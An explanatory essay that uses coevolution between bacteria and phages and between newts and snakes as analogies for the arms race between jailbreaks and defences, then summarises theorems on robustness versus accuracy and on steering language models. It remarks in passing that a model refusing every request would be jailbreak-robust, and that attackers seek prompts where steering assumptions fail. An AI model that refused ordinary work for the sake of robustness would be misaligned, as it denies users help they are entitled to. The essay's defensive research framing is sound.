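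*Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* reports that mutations that protect against nitrofurantoin also reduced competitive fitness, by up to 10% in experiments, and that compensatory adaptation could reduce this loss.

This helps to explain why resistance usually persists after doctors stop prescribing a drug. If resistance always lowered fitness by 12%, resistant bacteria should soon disappear. Melnyk and colleagues found that resistance often becomes less common but rarely disappears, and in some places it has increased. They think that mutations that give resistance without lowering fitness are too rare to be the main reason. Compensation and genetic linkage are more likely reasons. In genetic linkage, a resistance gene persists because it sits beside another gene that the bacterium still needs.

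These mutations arise by chance, but a developer can deliberately achieve a similar effect by retraining a safety classifier to block fewer harmless requests while catching the same jailbreaks. Measurements from the first weeks after a safeguard's release may therefore overstate its long-run cost.

### Bacteria against phages

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and unlike antibiotics they can evolve in response to a defence. A phage starts an infection by attaching to a particular molecule on the cell's surface, its receptor. Bacteria can escape by altering or losing the receptor, and the phage may then evolve to attach to the altered receptor or to a different molecule. Researchers can freeze samples as the two evolve and later test bacteria from one date against phages from another.

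Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, count one cycle as the bacteria evolving resistance and the phage then overcoming it. Early experiments, mostly with a laboratory strain called *E. coli* B, lasted only 0.5 to 1.5 cycles. They ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome.

Lenski and Levin explained this by the number of mutations available to each side. Many mutations can damage or remove a receptor, but very few allow a phage to attach to the altered one. They estimated that in a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre, a suitable phage mutant would appear at a rate of 0.000016 per hour, which Dennehy reports as an average wait of more than seven years.

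These races ended because the phages could no longer evolve ways to infect the resistant bacteria, and the cost of resistance had little to do with it. The phages often persisted at low density, probably because some susceptible bacteria survived in films on the vessel walls. When Schrag and Mittler prevented these films by regularly moving the culture to new vessels, the phages went extinct. A few attacks that still succeed are therefore poor evidence that attackers are adapting, since they may all be hitting targets that never acquired the defence.

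Even a decisive defence can fail if the attacker evolves a way around it. In later experiments, *E. coli* defended itself against the phage lambda by making less of the receptor that lambda attaches to. Lambda then evolved to use a second receptor, and a much longer arms race followed. Koskella and Brockhurst also suspect that *E. coli* B was a poor choice for studying long races, because decades in laboratories had left it with defects in the surface molecules to which many phages attach.

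The most thoroughly studied long arms race is between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations in nutrient-rich liquid, the bacteria became resistant to more and more phages, and the phages became able to infect more and more bacteria. Hall and colleagues reported in 2011 that both sides then stopped broadening their range and fluctuating selection took over, with phages evolving to infect whichever bacteria were common and rare bacteria gaining an advantage.

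Dennehy notes that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage in the tests, and phages that infected every bacterium. These types did not take over, which Hall and colleagues attributed to fitness losses that grew as the range broadened. A shortage of useful mutations therefore can't easily explain why this race stopped. Resistance mutations alter surface molecules that the bacterium needs for other purposes, and phages with a broad range seem to grow less well. The defence stopped at an intermediate level, so phages could still infect many of the bacteria.

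Gómez and Buckling studied the same bacterium and phage in soil, also in 2011. There, their coevolution fluctuated from the start, and broad resistance reduced the bacterium's fitness far more than in nutrient-rich laboratory liquid, according to Lopez Pascua and colleagues. Soil differs from laboratory liquid in many ways, so the experiment could not show which difference mattered.

Lopez Pascua and colleagues varied only the food supply. They grew six cultures of the bacterium and phage in a rich liquid and six in a liquid with a tenth of the nutrients, moving a hundredth of each culture to a fresh tube every two days. After 12 transfers, about 80 bacterial generations, they picked 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of six dates. They tested every sampled phage against every sampled bacterium from the same culture, for a total of 14,400 tests per culture. In an arms race, phages should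 infect bacteria from their past more easily than bacteria from their future.

Five of the six rich cultures showed this pattern, but only two of the six poor ones did. In three of the poor cultures, resistance and infectivity changed significantly over time but in no consistent direction, as they would if ranges were rising and falling. More food shifted the contest back towards escalation, though the exact proportions are uncertain with only six cultures of each kind. The shift has two possible causes. Well-fed bacteria may lose less fitness by being resistant, and their larger numbers may also make resistance more beneficial, as in the sliding-scale model. Other experiments support the second explanation, since shaking the culture, which brings bacteria and phages together more often, is enough on its own to speed up the arms race.

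If jailbreak defence works in the same way, cheaper computing could prolong the arms race, because each extra safeguard would take a smaller share of a developer's budget. Developers of popular models, which attract more attackers, would also have more reason to keep adding defences.

Whether bacteria and phages escalate or cycle can depend on where the phage attaches, as well as on their surroundings. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, describe an experiment with six phages and another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some of the phages attached to hair-like structures called pili. Bacteria could resist them by growing fewer pili, but then they moved less well, and the contest fluctuated. Phages that attached to molecules in the cell's outer coat produced an arms race with the same host.

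Jdeed and colleagues reviewed more than fifty articles and conclude that arms races are usually short-term, fading mainly because broad resistance and broad infectivity increasingly reduce fitness. They also find that limited resources and a limited supply of useful mutations slow escalation. Arms races may resume after giving way to fluctuating selection, because bacteria and phages can split into separate groups whose members interact mainly with each other, and a new arms race can start within each group.

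### Life outside the flask

Laboratory tests can miss the drawbacks of a defence. Dennehy describes a plant bacterium that resists a phage by losing its pili. It grows as well as its ancestor in a flask, but in the wild it needs pili to hold on to leaves. *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes pneumonia and other infections in people, often resists phages by losing its outer capsule. Le Bris, Chen and colleagues (*Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, 2025) report that strains without a capsule cause less severe disease in mice, and that escaping one phage can leave the bacterium vulnerable to others. A test of growth in liquid would miss both drawbacks. Tests of AI safeguards have a similar weakness if they cover only short questions, because a defence that hardly affects those may still interrupt a long programming task.

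Laboratory experiments may also make arms races look more common than they are. Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado (2026), in *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, argue that dense, well-mixed and well-fed cultures exaggerate how fast phages and bacteria evolve against each other. They think long-term stability may be normal in nature. In one of their examples, a phage genome from human faeces about 1,300 years old is 97.7% identical to the genomes of phages living in human guts on another continent today.

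That evidence is still quite compatible with a contest, however. Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado themselves note that a single mutation can sometimes change which bacteria a phage infects. A genome could go through many such changes, in either direction, and still be 97.7% the same.

Much of the evidence that growing fitness losses turn escalation into cycling comes from one strain of *P. fluorescens* and one phage, over about 450 bacterial generations. Koskella and Brockhurst ask for experiments on a much wider range of bacteria and phages before anyone generalises. Laboratory cultures also contain few of the competitors, predators and hiding places that could change how much a defence reduces fitness in nature. Bacteria can go through hundreds of generations in a few months, but newts and the snakes that eat them would need centuries, so biologists have to study such slow races by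 examining the differences they have left between wild populations.

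## Field surveys of where coevolution escalates and where it stops

Biologists can see a slow arms race at several stages by surveying many places at once. If the same two species live together in dozens of valleys, some pairs of populations may be early in a race, others may be far along, and a few may have stopped. It is hard to tell which place is at which stage.

Much of this work uses the biologist John N. Thompson's geographic mosaic theory of coevolution. A species usually consists of many genetically distinct populations that live in different conditions. According to the Thompson Lab's *The Geographic Mosaic of Coevolution*, coevolution happens in these local populations, and what biologists see in the species as a whole is the sum of the local results.

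### Hotspots, coldspots and gene flow

In a coevolutionary hotspot, two species exert reciprocal selection, so each affects which traits help the other survive and reproduce. In a coldspot, at least one species is unaffected, perhaps because the other doesn't live there. In the theory, the same traits can also have different effects in different environments, so two species may harm each other in one place and benefit each other elsewhere. Thompson calls this variation a selection mosaic. Mutation, chance, local extinction and gene flow (the movement of genes between populations) keep changing which traits are present in each place, a process called "trait remixing".

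Gene flow can make a coldspot look like a hotspot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resistance to a poison is useless in a coldspot and reduces its carriers' offspring by 5%. Without migration, resistance would disappear. Now suppose that in every generation 1% of the coldspot's population are newcomers from a hotspot where every animal is resistant. In organisms with one copy of each gene, the resistant share settles at the migration rate divided by the reduction in offspring, which is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. If newcomers make up 5% or more, resistance takes over the coldspot completely.

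Gomulkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2000), in *Hot Spots, Cold Spots, and the Geographic Mosaic Theory of Coevolution*, used a matching-alleles model of two species that coevolve in some places (hotspots) but not in others (coldspots). Hotspots could influence evolution across the whole range without being everywhere, but rare ones had a disproportionate effect only when selection there was relatively strong. Uneven gene flow sometimes produced a stable state in which a species did as badly as possible in hotspots and as well as possible in coldspots, or the reverse. Hotspots and coldspots ended up with different gene frequencies only under some conditions, so two places with similar animals may still differ in whether the species are coevolving.

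Coldspots may also help an arms race to last. *Beyond genes‐for‐behaviour* reviews research on birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. These parasites have survived for millions of years, even though every host should eventually evolve defences good enough to defeat them. One explanation is that hosts lose their defences in coldspots, where they no longer need them, and the parasites can later return. Other work cited in the review suggests that long-term success depends on variation in how much harm the parasites do.

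### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

The best-known field example is from western North America, where newts of the genus *Taricha* have tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison blocks sodium channels, the pores that nerve and muscle cells use to send electrical signals. Some newts carry 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. The common garter snake eats these newts as well as other amphibians, and in many places it has evolved sodium channels in its muscles that the toxin can't easily block.

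The snakes' resistance and the newts' toxicity both build on much older changes. Virginia Tech (2016) reports that resistant muscle can evolve only in snakes that already have resistant nerves, which the ancestors of garter snakes gained almost 40 million years ago. The newts' extreme toxicity developed from lower levels that evolved about 30 million years ago, according to *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts*. The newts also had to evolve resistance to their own poison.

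Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They chemically measured the toxin in skin from the backs of 383 newts to estimate the total in each newt's skin. For the snakes, they used earlier tests in which researchers timed 2,449 snakes on a racetrack before and after injecting them with toxin. A population's resistance is the dose that halves its average speed.

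The researchers then had to convert the two measurements to a common scale. They express a snake's dose in units of 0.01429 micrograms of toxin per gram of body weight, and a snake has to swallow 40 times the injected dose to suffer the same effect. If a population's half-speed dose is 100 units, for example, an average adult weighing 53 grams would slow to half speed after an injection of about 0.076 milligrams or after swallowing a newt with 3 milligrams of toxin.

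Hanifin and colleagues called a place mismatched if differences in toxicity or resistance could no longer affect what happened when a snake caught a newt. If eating a newt leaves a snake with less than 15% of its normal speed, the snake is paralysed or dead and the newt escapes. Above 85%, the snake is effectively unharmed and the newt dies. Only between these limits can a little more toxin or resistance make a difference. They also measured how far apart the two species were, with

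d = (log R − log T)/√2,

where R is the swallowed dose that halves the snakes' speed and T is the average toxin in a local newt. They added a tiny constant to both numbers so that newts without toxin could have a logarithm. When d is zero, an average newt halves an average snake's speed. Mismatch began at about d = 0.6, where the snakes could withstand roughly seven times the toxin in an average newt.

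Places with more toxin generally had more resistant snakes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But toxin and resistance were mismatched in 10 of the 28 places, and in all ten the snakes' resistance outmatched the toxin.

| Places | Newts | Snakes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 matched | From slightly toxic to extremely toxic | Resistance roughly in step with the newts |
| 4 nearly mismatched | Low toxicity; only the most toxic slow a snake | Low resistance, but ahead |
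| 6 mismatched, low levels | Little or no toxin | Close to the resistance of their ancestors |
| 4 mismatched, high levels | Moderately to highly toxic | The most resistant known |

The result seems to contradict the life-dinner principle of Dawkins and Krebs, which holds that prey should out-evolve predators because prey risk their lives and predators risk only a meal. But a garter snake can die if it attacks too poisonous a newt, and Hanifin and colleagues suggest that deadly prey may reverse the usual imbalance. Another possible reason is that snakes can become much more resistant in a single step. In one of the mismatched populations, extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in the channel protein.

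The survey covered only places where both species live, so it would have missed any place where newts had become so toxic that the snakes died out. That outcome seems unlikely, though, because garter snakes have other food.

### The speed that resistant snakes lose

Sodium channels must let sodium through while keeping the toxin out, and a change that improves one function can damage the other. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability*, tested for this trade-off using racing times and DNA from 172 newborn snakes with wild-caught mothers. Each snake had run twice on a track with sensors, and its score was the average of its fastest half-metre in each run. The snakes came from California and the Pacific Northwest, two regions where resistance had evolved separately. They adjusted the analysis for each snake's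 length, weight and place of origin.

In California, snakes with two copies of the most resistant version of the channel gene crawled significantly more slowly than those with the ancestral version. Pacific Northwest snakes, whose resistant versions have fewer changes, showed no such difference. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found that more resistant snakes in the Northwest were slower, but it didn't determine which versions of the channel gene they had. Other genes may therefore also slow resistant snakes.

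Hague and colleagues tested how the mutations affected the channel itself by making frog eggs produce different versions of it. The most resistant version has four changes, and blocking half of these channels took 260 times as much toxin as blocking half of the ancestral ones. But these channels also functioned less well, needing a considerably larger voltage change to open, which could weaken the muscle. A version with only the first change took just 1.3 times as much toxin to block, so it gave the snakes little protection, but it showed no obvious loss of function and was, if anything, slightly easier to excite.

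This looks like the kind of accelerating cost that makes cycling more likely in gene-for-gene models. However, the evidence from racing snakes compares two separate lineages, because Californian snakes with only the first change were too rare to include. Hague and colleagues also didn't record signals from the snakes' own muscle fibres, which might partly compensate for the weaker channels.

A slower crawl does not necessarily mean fewer offspring, which is how laboratory biologists measure the cost of resistance. But other researchers have found that faster garter snakes survive better in some populations, probably because birds and mammals hunt them. The distribution of the resistant gene is also consistent with a cost. In California it goes from common to rare within about 150 kilometres, as one would expect if it helped snakes among toxic newts and harmed them elsewhere. *Coevolution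 with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels* (del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues, 2023) later described impaired channels in resistant snakes of two species, which makes the loss less likely to be peculiar to one version of the gene.

### Did the snakes' lead end the race?

At the four mismatched places with highly toxic newts, all in California, the average snake can eat any local newt without slowing down much. A slightly more toxic newt dies like the rest, so predation no longer favours more toxic newts. Slightly more resistance doesn't help a snake either, so in that sense the race has stopped with the predator ahead.

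Hanifin and colleagues describe the snakes' escape as at least temporary. Newts elsewhere are more toxic, so the Californian newts have probably not reached a physical limit, and a new mutation or the arrival of more toxic newts could restart the race. It could also restart if making toxin and resisting it both reduce fitness. Both traits should then decline once they no longer give an advantage, until a small rise in toxicity is useful again.

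A decline of this kind should leave some mismatched places with intermediate levels of toxin and resistance, but the survey found none. The six mismatched places with very low levels might have gone through a complete decline, but their newts are about as toxic as related newts in Europe and Asia, and Hanifin and colleagues think these places probably never had an arms race. The evidence against decline is fairly weak, though, because the four escaped populations belong to two related groups of snakes. The escape may therefore have happened only once or twice, which would have given a survey few chances to observe a decline in progress.

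Later work also questioned whether the newts had been responding to the snakes at all. The Molecular Ecologist's *Population genetics takes the "co" out of snake-newt coevolution (maybe)* (2019) points out that newts have other predators and that biologists still know little about how newts produce their toxin.

In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) examined 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine places along the coast of Washington and Oregon. They compared the newts' toxin and the snakes' resistance, as well as points in the animals' DNA that selection probably doesn't affect, about 1,000 in the snakes and 3,600 in the newts. The DNA comparisons show how closely related the populations are and roughly what differences to expect without local adaptation.

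The snakes clearly departed from that expectation. Newt toxin explained about 50% of the variation in snake resistance, and the snakes' relatedness to each other did not significantly predict resistance. Among the newts, relatedness alone explained about 82% of the variation in toxin. After the analysis accounted for relatedness, snake resistance explained no further variation in toxin.

The geographic evidence supports the same conclusion. Along the 611-kilometre line of sites, the midpoint of the change in newt toxin was only 19 kilometres from the midpoint of the genetic change among newts. For the snakes, the midpoints for resistance and for genetic change were 310 kilometres apart. Snakes seem to have adapted to the newts they met, while the newts' toxicity mostly followed their ancestry.

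The newts may still have evolved in response to snakes. If snakes made newts more toxic in a few hotspots and the newts' genes then spread outwards, closely related populations would also have similar toxicity. Hague and colleagues think that coevolution probably produced the extreme levels in central Oregon. The nine sites also lie in a north–south line, so relatedness and climate both change with latitude and their effects are hard to separate. When the analysis accounted for climate first, the effect of relatedness fell just short of statistical significance.

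Together, the two surveys suggest that snakes have adapted to newts in many places and, in a few of them, have gained a lead that removes further pressure. How far the newts have adapted in return is much less certain.

### Parsnips, snails and hummingbirds

Wild parsnips defend themselves with chemicals against the parsnip webworm, a caterpillar that eats them. In a 2003 survey, Zangerl and Berenbaum found plants and insects mismatched in 8 of 20 populations, close to the proportion among newts and snakes. *Dos and don'ts of testing the geographic mosaic theory of coevolution* (Gomulkiewicz, Drown and colleagues, 2007) reports that the best predictor of a mismatch was how near the population was to webworms living on a different host plant. Insects adapted to the other plant were probably moving in and mating with the local ones, so a mismatch there may come from migration rather than from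 one side having won. Biologists have also suggested that costs cause this race to cycle over the long term, but there was no sign of such cycling in the newt survey.

A third species can also change how two others coevolve. Benkman and colleagues have shown that crossbills, finches that eat the seeds in pine cones, coevolve differently with lodgepole pines where red squirrels compete for the same seeds.

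Defences don't always follow relatedness as they do in the newts. Chaves-Campos, Johnson and Hulsey (2011), in *Spatial Geographic Mosaic in an Aquatic Predator-Prey Network*, measured how well the shells of three snail species resisted crushing in 11 communities in a Mexican valley, where some fish have jaws suited to crushing snails. Shell strength varied from place to place, but neither distance nor genetic similarity explained the differences in any species. This makes shared ancestry an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show that the fish caused the differences.

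Coldspots can also be one-sided, with only one species under pressure from the other. The sword-billed hummingbird feeds from flowers with very long tubes, a relationship that benefits both. *Range overlap between the sword-billed hummingbird and its guild of long-flowered species* reports that in the south of the bird's range bills average 97 millimetres, while the tubes of three local flower species average 110, 113 and 173 millimetres. Birds with longer bills should do better there, but the flowers should be under no matching pressure. At the snakes' escape sites, neither species should be under pressure from the other. The hummingbird researchers inferred the pressure from the lengths. The main dispute over the theory is whether biologists can justifiably do that.

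### Evidence of selection on both sides

The geographic mosaic theory predicts that traits will vary from place to place, that the traits of two interacting species will match in some places but not others, and that few coevolved traits will spread through a whole species. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues argued in 2007 that finding these patterns is not enough to confirm the theory. Two of them had helped build the hotspot model of 2000, so they were not opponents of the theory.

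They simulated a host and a parasite in two isolated populations that differed only in their starting gene frequencies. Neither population was a coldspot. After 4,000 generations their average traits were very different because their cycles were out of phase. A biologist who sampled both at that moment could easily have mistaken them for a hotspot and a coldspot.

Nuismer (2006), in *Parasite Local Adaptation in a Geographic Mosaic*, found that modelled coevolution in a geographic mosaic could produce almost any pattern of local adaptation, including populations that were badly adapted to their local opponents. A survey that reports only how well species match their neighbours is therefore not evidence for or against the theory.

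The newt and snake study of 2020 raises the more basic problem that two species can match closely even if only one of them has been adapting. If newts' toxicity varies from place to place because of their ancestry, and snakes adapt to the local newts, resistant snakes will still live alongside toxic newts. Showing coevolution requires evidence that each species has affected the other's survival or reproduction.

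Hanifin and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that a match doesn't prove a hotspot, because other predators or hidden drawbacks may cancel the pressure that each species puts on the other. They argue that a mismatch is easier to interpret. If even the most toxic newt can't slow the local snakes, small differences in toxin can't affect which newts the snakes kill. Their data therefore support their claim that the race has stopped in some places better than any claim that it continues in the others. But they estimated the effect on snakes from laboratory doses and did not follow wild animals to count survivors or offspring.

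Few teams could test the whole theory at once, so Gomulkiewicz and colleagues propose a series of steps. Biologists should first learn where the two species live and which traits probably matter. They should then record individual encounters in the wild, noting the traits of both animals and how the encounter affected each one's survival or reproduction, and use regression to estimate selection on both species. They need to measure gene flow and look for coldspots only after they have found reciprocal selection somewhere.

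Coldspots are harder to establish than hotspots. Researchers may fail to find selection only because their sample was too small or they measured the wrong trait, so the clearest coldspots are places where one of the species is absent. In 2007 Gomulkiewicz and colleagues knew of no rigorous demonstration of a selection mosaic in any pair of species. They thought the full set of tests could take many years and several research teams, but the early steps were feasible even for little-known species. They also recommended comparing the traits with neutral DNA, as the 2020 study later did for newts and snakes.

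## Theorems on whether robustness must reduce accuracy

Biologists can measure the disadvantages of resistance only in the organisms they test. In machine learning, a mathematician can sometimes prove that every defence of a certain kind must reduce accuracy, or that some defence does not. Such a proof covers cases that nobody has tried, but it applies only where its assumptions are true.

Most of the theorems concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. The attacker may change each input slightly to cause an error, for example by altering each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Both measures also make sense for a safety classifier, although someone attempting a jailbreak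 can rewrite a request completely.

### Features that an attacker can flip

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability, and has two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals the true class with probability p, and the opposite class otherwise.
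- Each of d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on +η for class +1 and on −η for class −1, where η is small.

The average of many weak features predicts the class far better than any one of them. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single feature points to the right class only 51% of the time, while the average does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η (0.06 here) can move the centre of each weak feature to the other side of zero, so that their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1.

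Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The 19% limit follows from counting cases. The reliable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, which it can do only by following the weak features. The attacker then flips the weak features of the other 95%. Each altered input now looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the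 95% right, or 19% of all inputs. For the remaining 5%, every feature now indicates the wrong class, and including these inputs doesn't raise the limit.

A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack. One that ignores the weak features gets 95% with or without an attack, so giving up a little standard accuracy can greatly increase robustness. More training data would not remove the limit, which applies even when the probabilities are known exactly.

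The result depends on two assumptions. The attacker must be strong enough to flip all the weak features, and the one feature it can't flip must sometimes be wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use the reliable feature alone and never make a mistake. Even a small improvement in that feature can raise the limit on robust accuracy sharply. For a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, the limit is 19% when p = 0.95 and 99% when p = 0.99.

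### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the mistakes that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, for an attacker to push them across. A trade-off exists only if reducing boundary error increases natural error, and this equation doesn't prove that it does, because the equation is true of every classifier by definition.

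In one example, robustness must reduce accuracy. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into bands of width ε that alternate between the negative and the positive class. An attacker who can change an input by ε can always move it into a band of the other class.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every band correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
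| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The most robust classifier here is one whose output does not depend on its input. A chatbot that refused every request would be robust to jailbreaks in much the same way.

The paper also introduced TRADES, a training method that combines the two kinds of error. One term rewards correct answers, the other penalises answers that change when the input changes slightly, and the developer chooses how much weight to give each. In the example with bands, moving the weight from one extreme to the other changes the result from the fully accurate classifier to the constant one. Whether a developer faces this choice in practice depends on whether inputs from opposite classes lie within the attacker's reach of each other, as the example assumes.

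### When classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested that assumption on real images. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that for such data there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to any attack that moves an input by less than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. After the attack, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

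Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually let an attacker change each value by no more than 0.031, which is far less than half that distance. The classes in the other three collections were also far enough apart, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in a collection of house numbers.

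Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to classifying images of this kind. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, the bell curves extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap and are not r-separated. The attack in that construction must also be at least as large as the distance between the centres of the two classes, while the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

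Proving that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to find it. Building the one in the proof requires knowing every possible member of each class, whereas a developer has only a sample. The networks Yang and colleagues trained for robustness still lost some accuracy. They attribute this loss to training methods that don't carry over well enough to new images. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accepted that a perfect classifier might exist for a particular set of images, but argued that current models may still get their accuracy from fragile features and would lose some of it if training stopped them from using those features.

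The two theorems are compatible because they describe different data. So for jailbreaks, the distance between harmful and harmless requests matters. A request for a birthday speech is presumably far from a request for a nerve agent. But two people may ask the same question about a software flaw, one to repair it and the other to exploit it, and no classifier that reads only the request can be right about both. The trade-off therefore seems hardest to avoid in subjects such as security and biology, where legitimate work and misuse look alike.

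A developer can sometimes separate such requests using information outside the text. Vetting customers, for example, gives the developer a feature that is harder to fake than the wording of a request, rather like a higher p in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. The defence then reduces capability by withholding access from anyone who hasn't been vetted.

Yang and colleagues warn that small pixel changes are only a small part of what attackers can do. Wide gaps between classes don't protect against an attacker who can change an input by any amount, and text has no agreed measure of distance for deciding which changes are small.

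### Robustness and model size

A defence can also require a larger model. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit change in its input. If the constant is small, an attacker can't change the output much by changing the input slightly.

Suppose a developer wants to fit n data points, each consisting of d numbers. A model generally needs about n parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to fit them at all. Bubeck and Sellke proved that it needs about n·d parameters to fit them smoothly. With N parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

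√(nd/N),

if one leaves out factors for the noise in the data and the closeness of the fit. With d = 100, a model that has just enough parameters to fit the data has a constant of at least about 10. Bringing it down to about 1 takes a hundred times as many parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. A single smooth function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N functions that differ noticeably from each other. One of them is likely to match the labels only if N is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

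The result depends on three assumptions. The parameters must not be astronomically large. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the data closely enough to fit part of that noise, so a developer may avoid the result by stopping training earlier. The data must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, as happens with points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. The factor d comes from isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a minimum of the order of √(n/N), which does not depend on the dimension of the data.

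Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer independent ways. If that number, the effective dimension, is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robust models need one to ten million parameters. In experiments by other researchers, networks became accurate and robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters. This is a rough match, but it is closer than the older rule of one parameter per data point. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were then training for robustness had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative.

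A Lipschitz constant is not informative for a program that only answers "block" or "allow", because its output jumps from one to the other. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, and again found that a model needs about n·d parameters to fit its data closely while keeping that distance large. Their result still assumes isoperimetry and some unavoidable error in the data. They consider it well suited to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because transformers' internal functions are generally not smooth in the sense that the earlier law requires.

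These laws set a minimum size for a robust model, but a model can be far larger than the minimum without being robust. If the laws apply to safeguards, part of the burden of robustness is the extra computing that a larger model needs. Developers who are building larger models for other reasons would already be using some of that computing.

### Steering and retraining language models

Language models produce text rather than a class label, so theorems about them usually compare safety with helpfulness. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As the model processes a prompt, the developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state at each layer. The vector points from examples of bad behaviour towards examples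 of good behaviour, and the developer can scale it to any strength.

They measured safety by the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one. Helpfulness was the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If s is the strength of the vector, B₀ the original safety score and P₀ the original helpfulness, their limits in the simplest case are

safety ≥ tanh(a·s + arctanh(B₀)),

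helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + b²s²/2)).

The function tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle. The constants a and b depend on the model and the behaviour. Weak steering lowers helpfulness in proportion to s². It raises safety in proportion to s, unless the model almost always misbehaves to begin with. Doubling a weak vector therefore doubles the gain in safety but quadruples the loss in helpfulness.

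Suppose a model refuses a quarter of harmful requests and answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated, and we treat the two limits as exact, steering has the following effects.

| Strength of steering | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 79% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% |
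| 4 | 95% | 64% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 31% |

The first step raises refusals by 23 percentage points and lowers accuracy by one point. The last step prevents nearly all the remaining failures but halves the model's accuracy. A developer would stop somewhere in between, as in the earlier two-dial example, where the loss from defence also rose with the square of the defence's strength.

The safety result assumes that the model's internal states for good and bad answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and that the steering vector reliably pushes towards the good side. If both assumptions hold for every prompt, strong enough steering defeats any jailbreak. An attacker would look for a prompt where one of them fails. The result on lost helpfulness assumes that the vector acts as random noise on unrelated knowledge.

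In tests on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the curves had the predicted shapes. At a steering strength of 2.5, the safety scores had gone from negative to positive and the loss in accuracy was still moderate. But Wolf and colleagues caution that the second assumption may fail for ordinary safety training, which makes many small changes for several behaviours at once and does not necessarily add random noise to everything else. Their finding of a quadratic loss therefore applies to steering, and developers who retrain their models may lose less accuracy.

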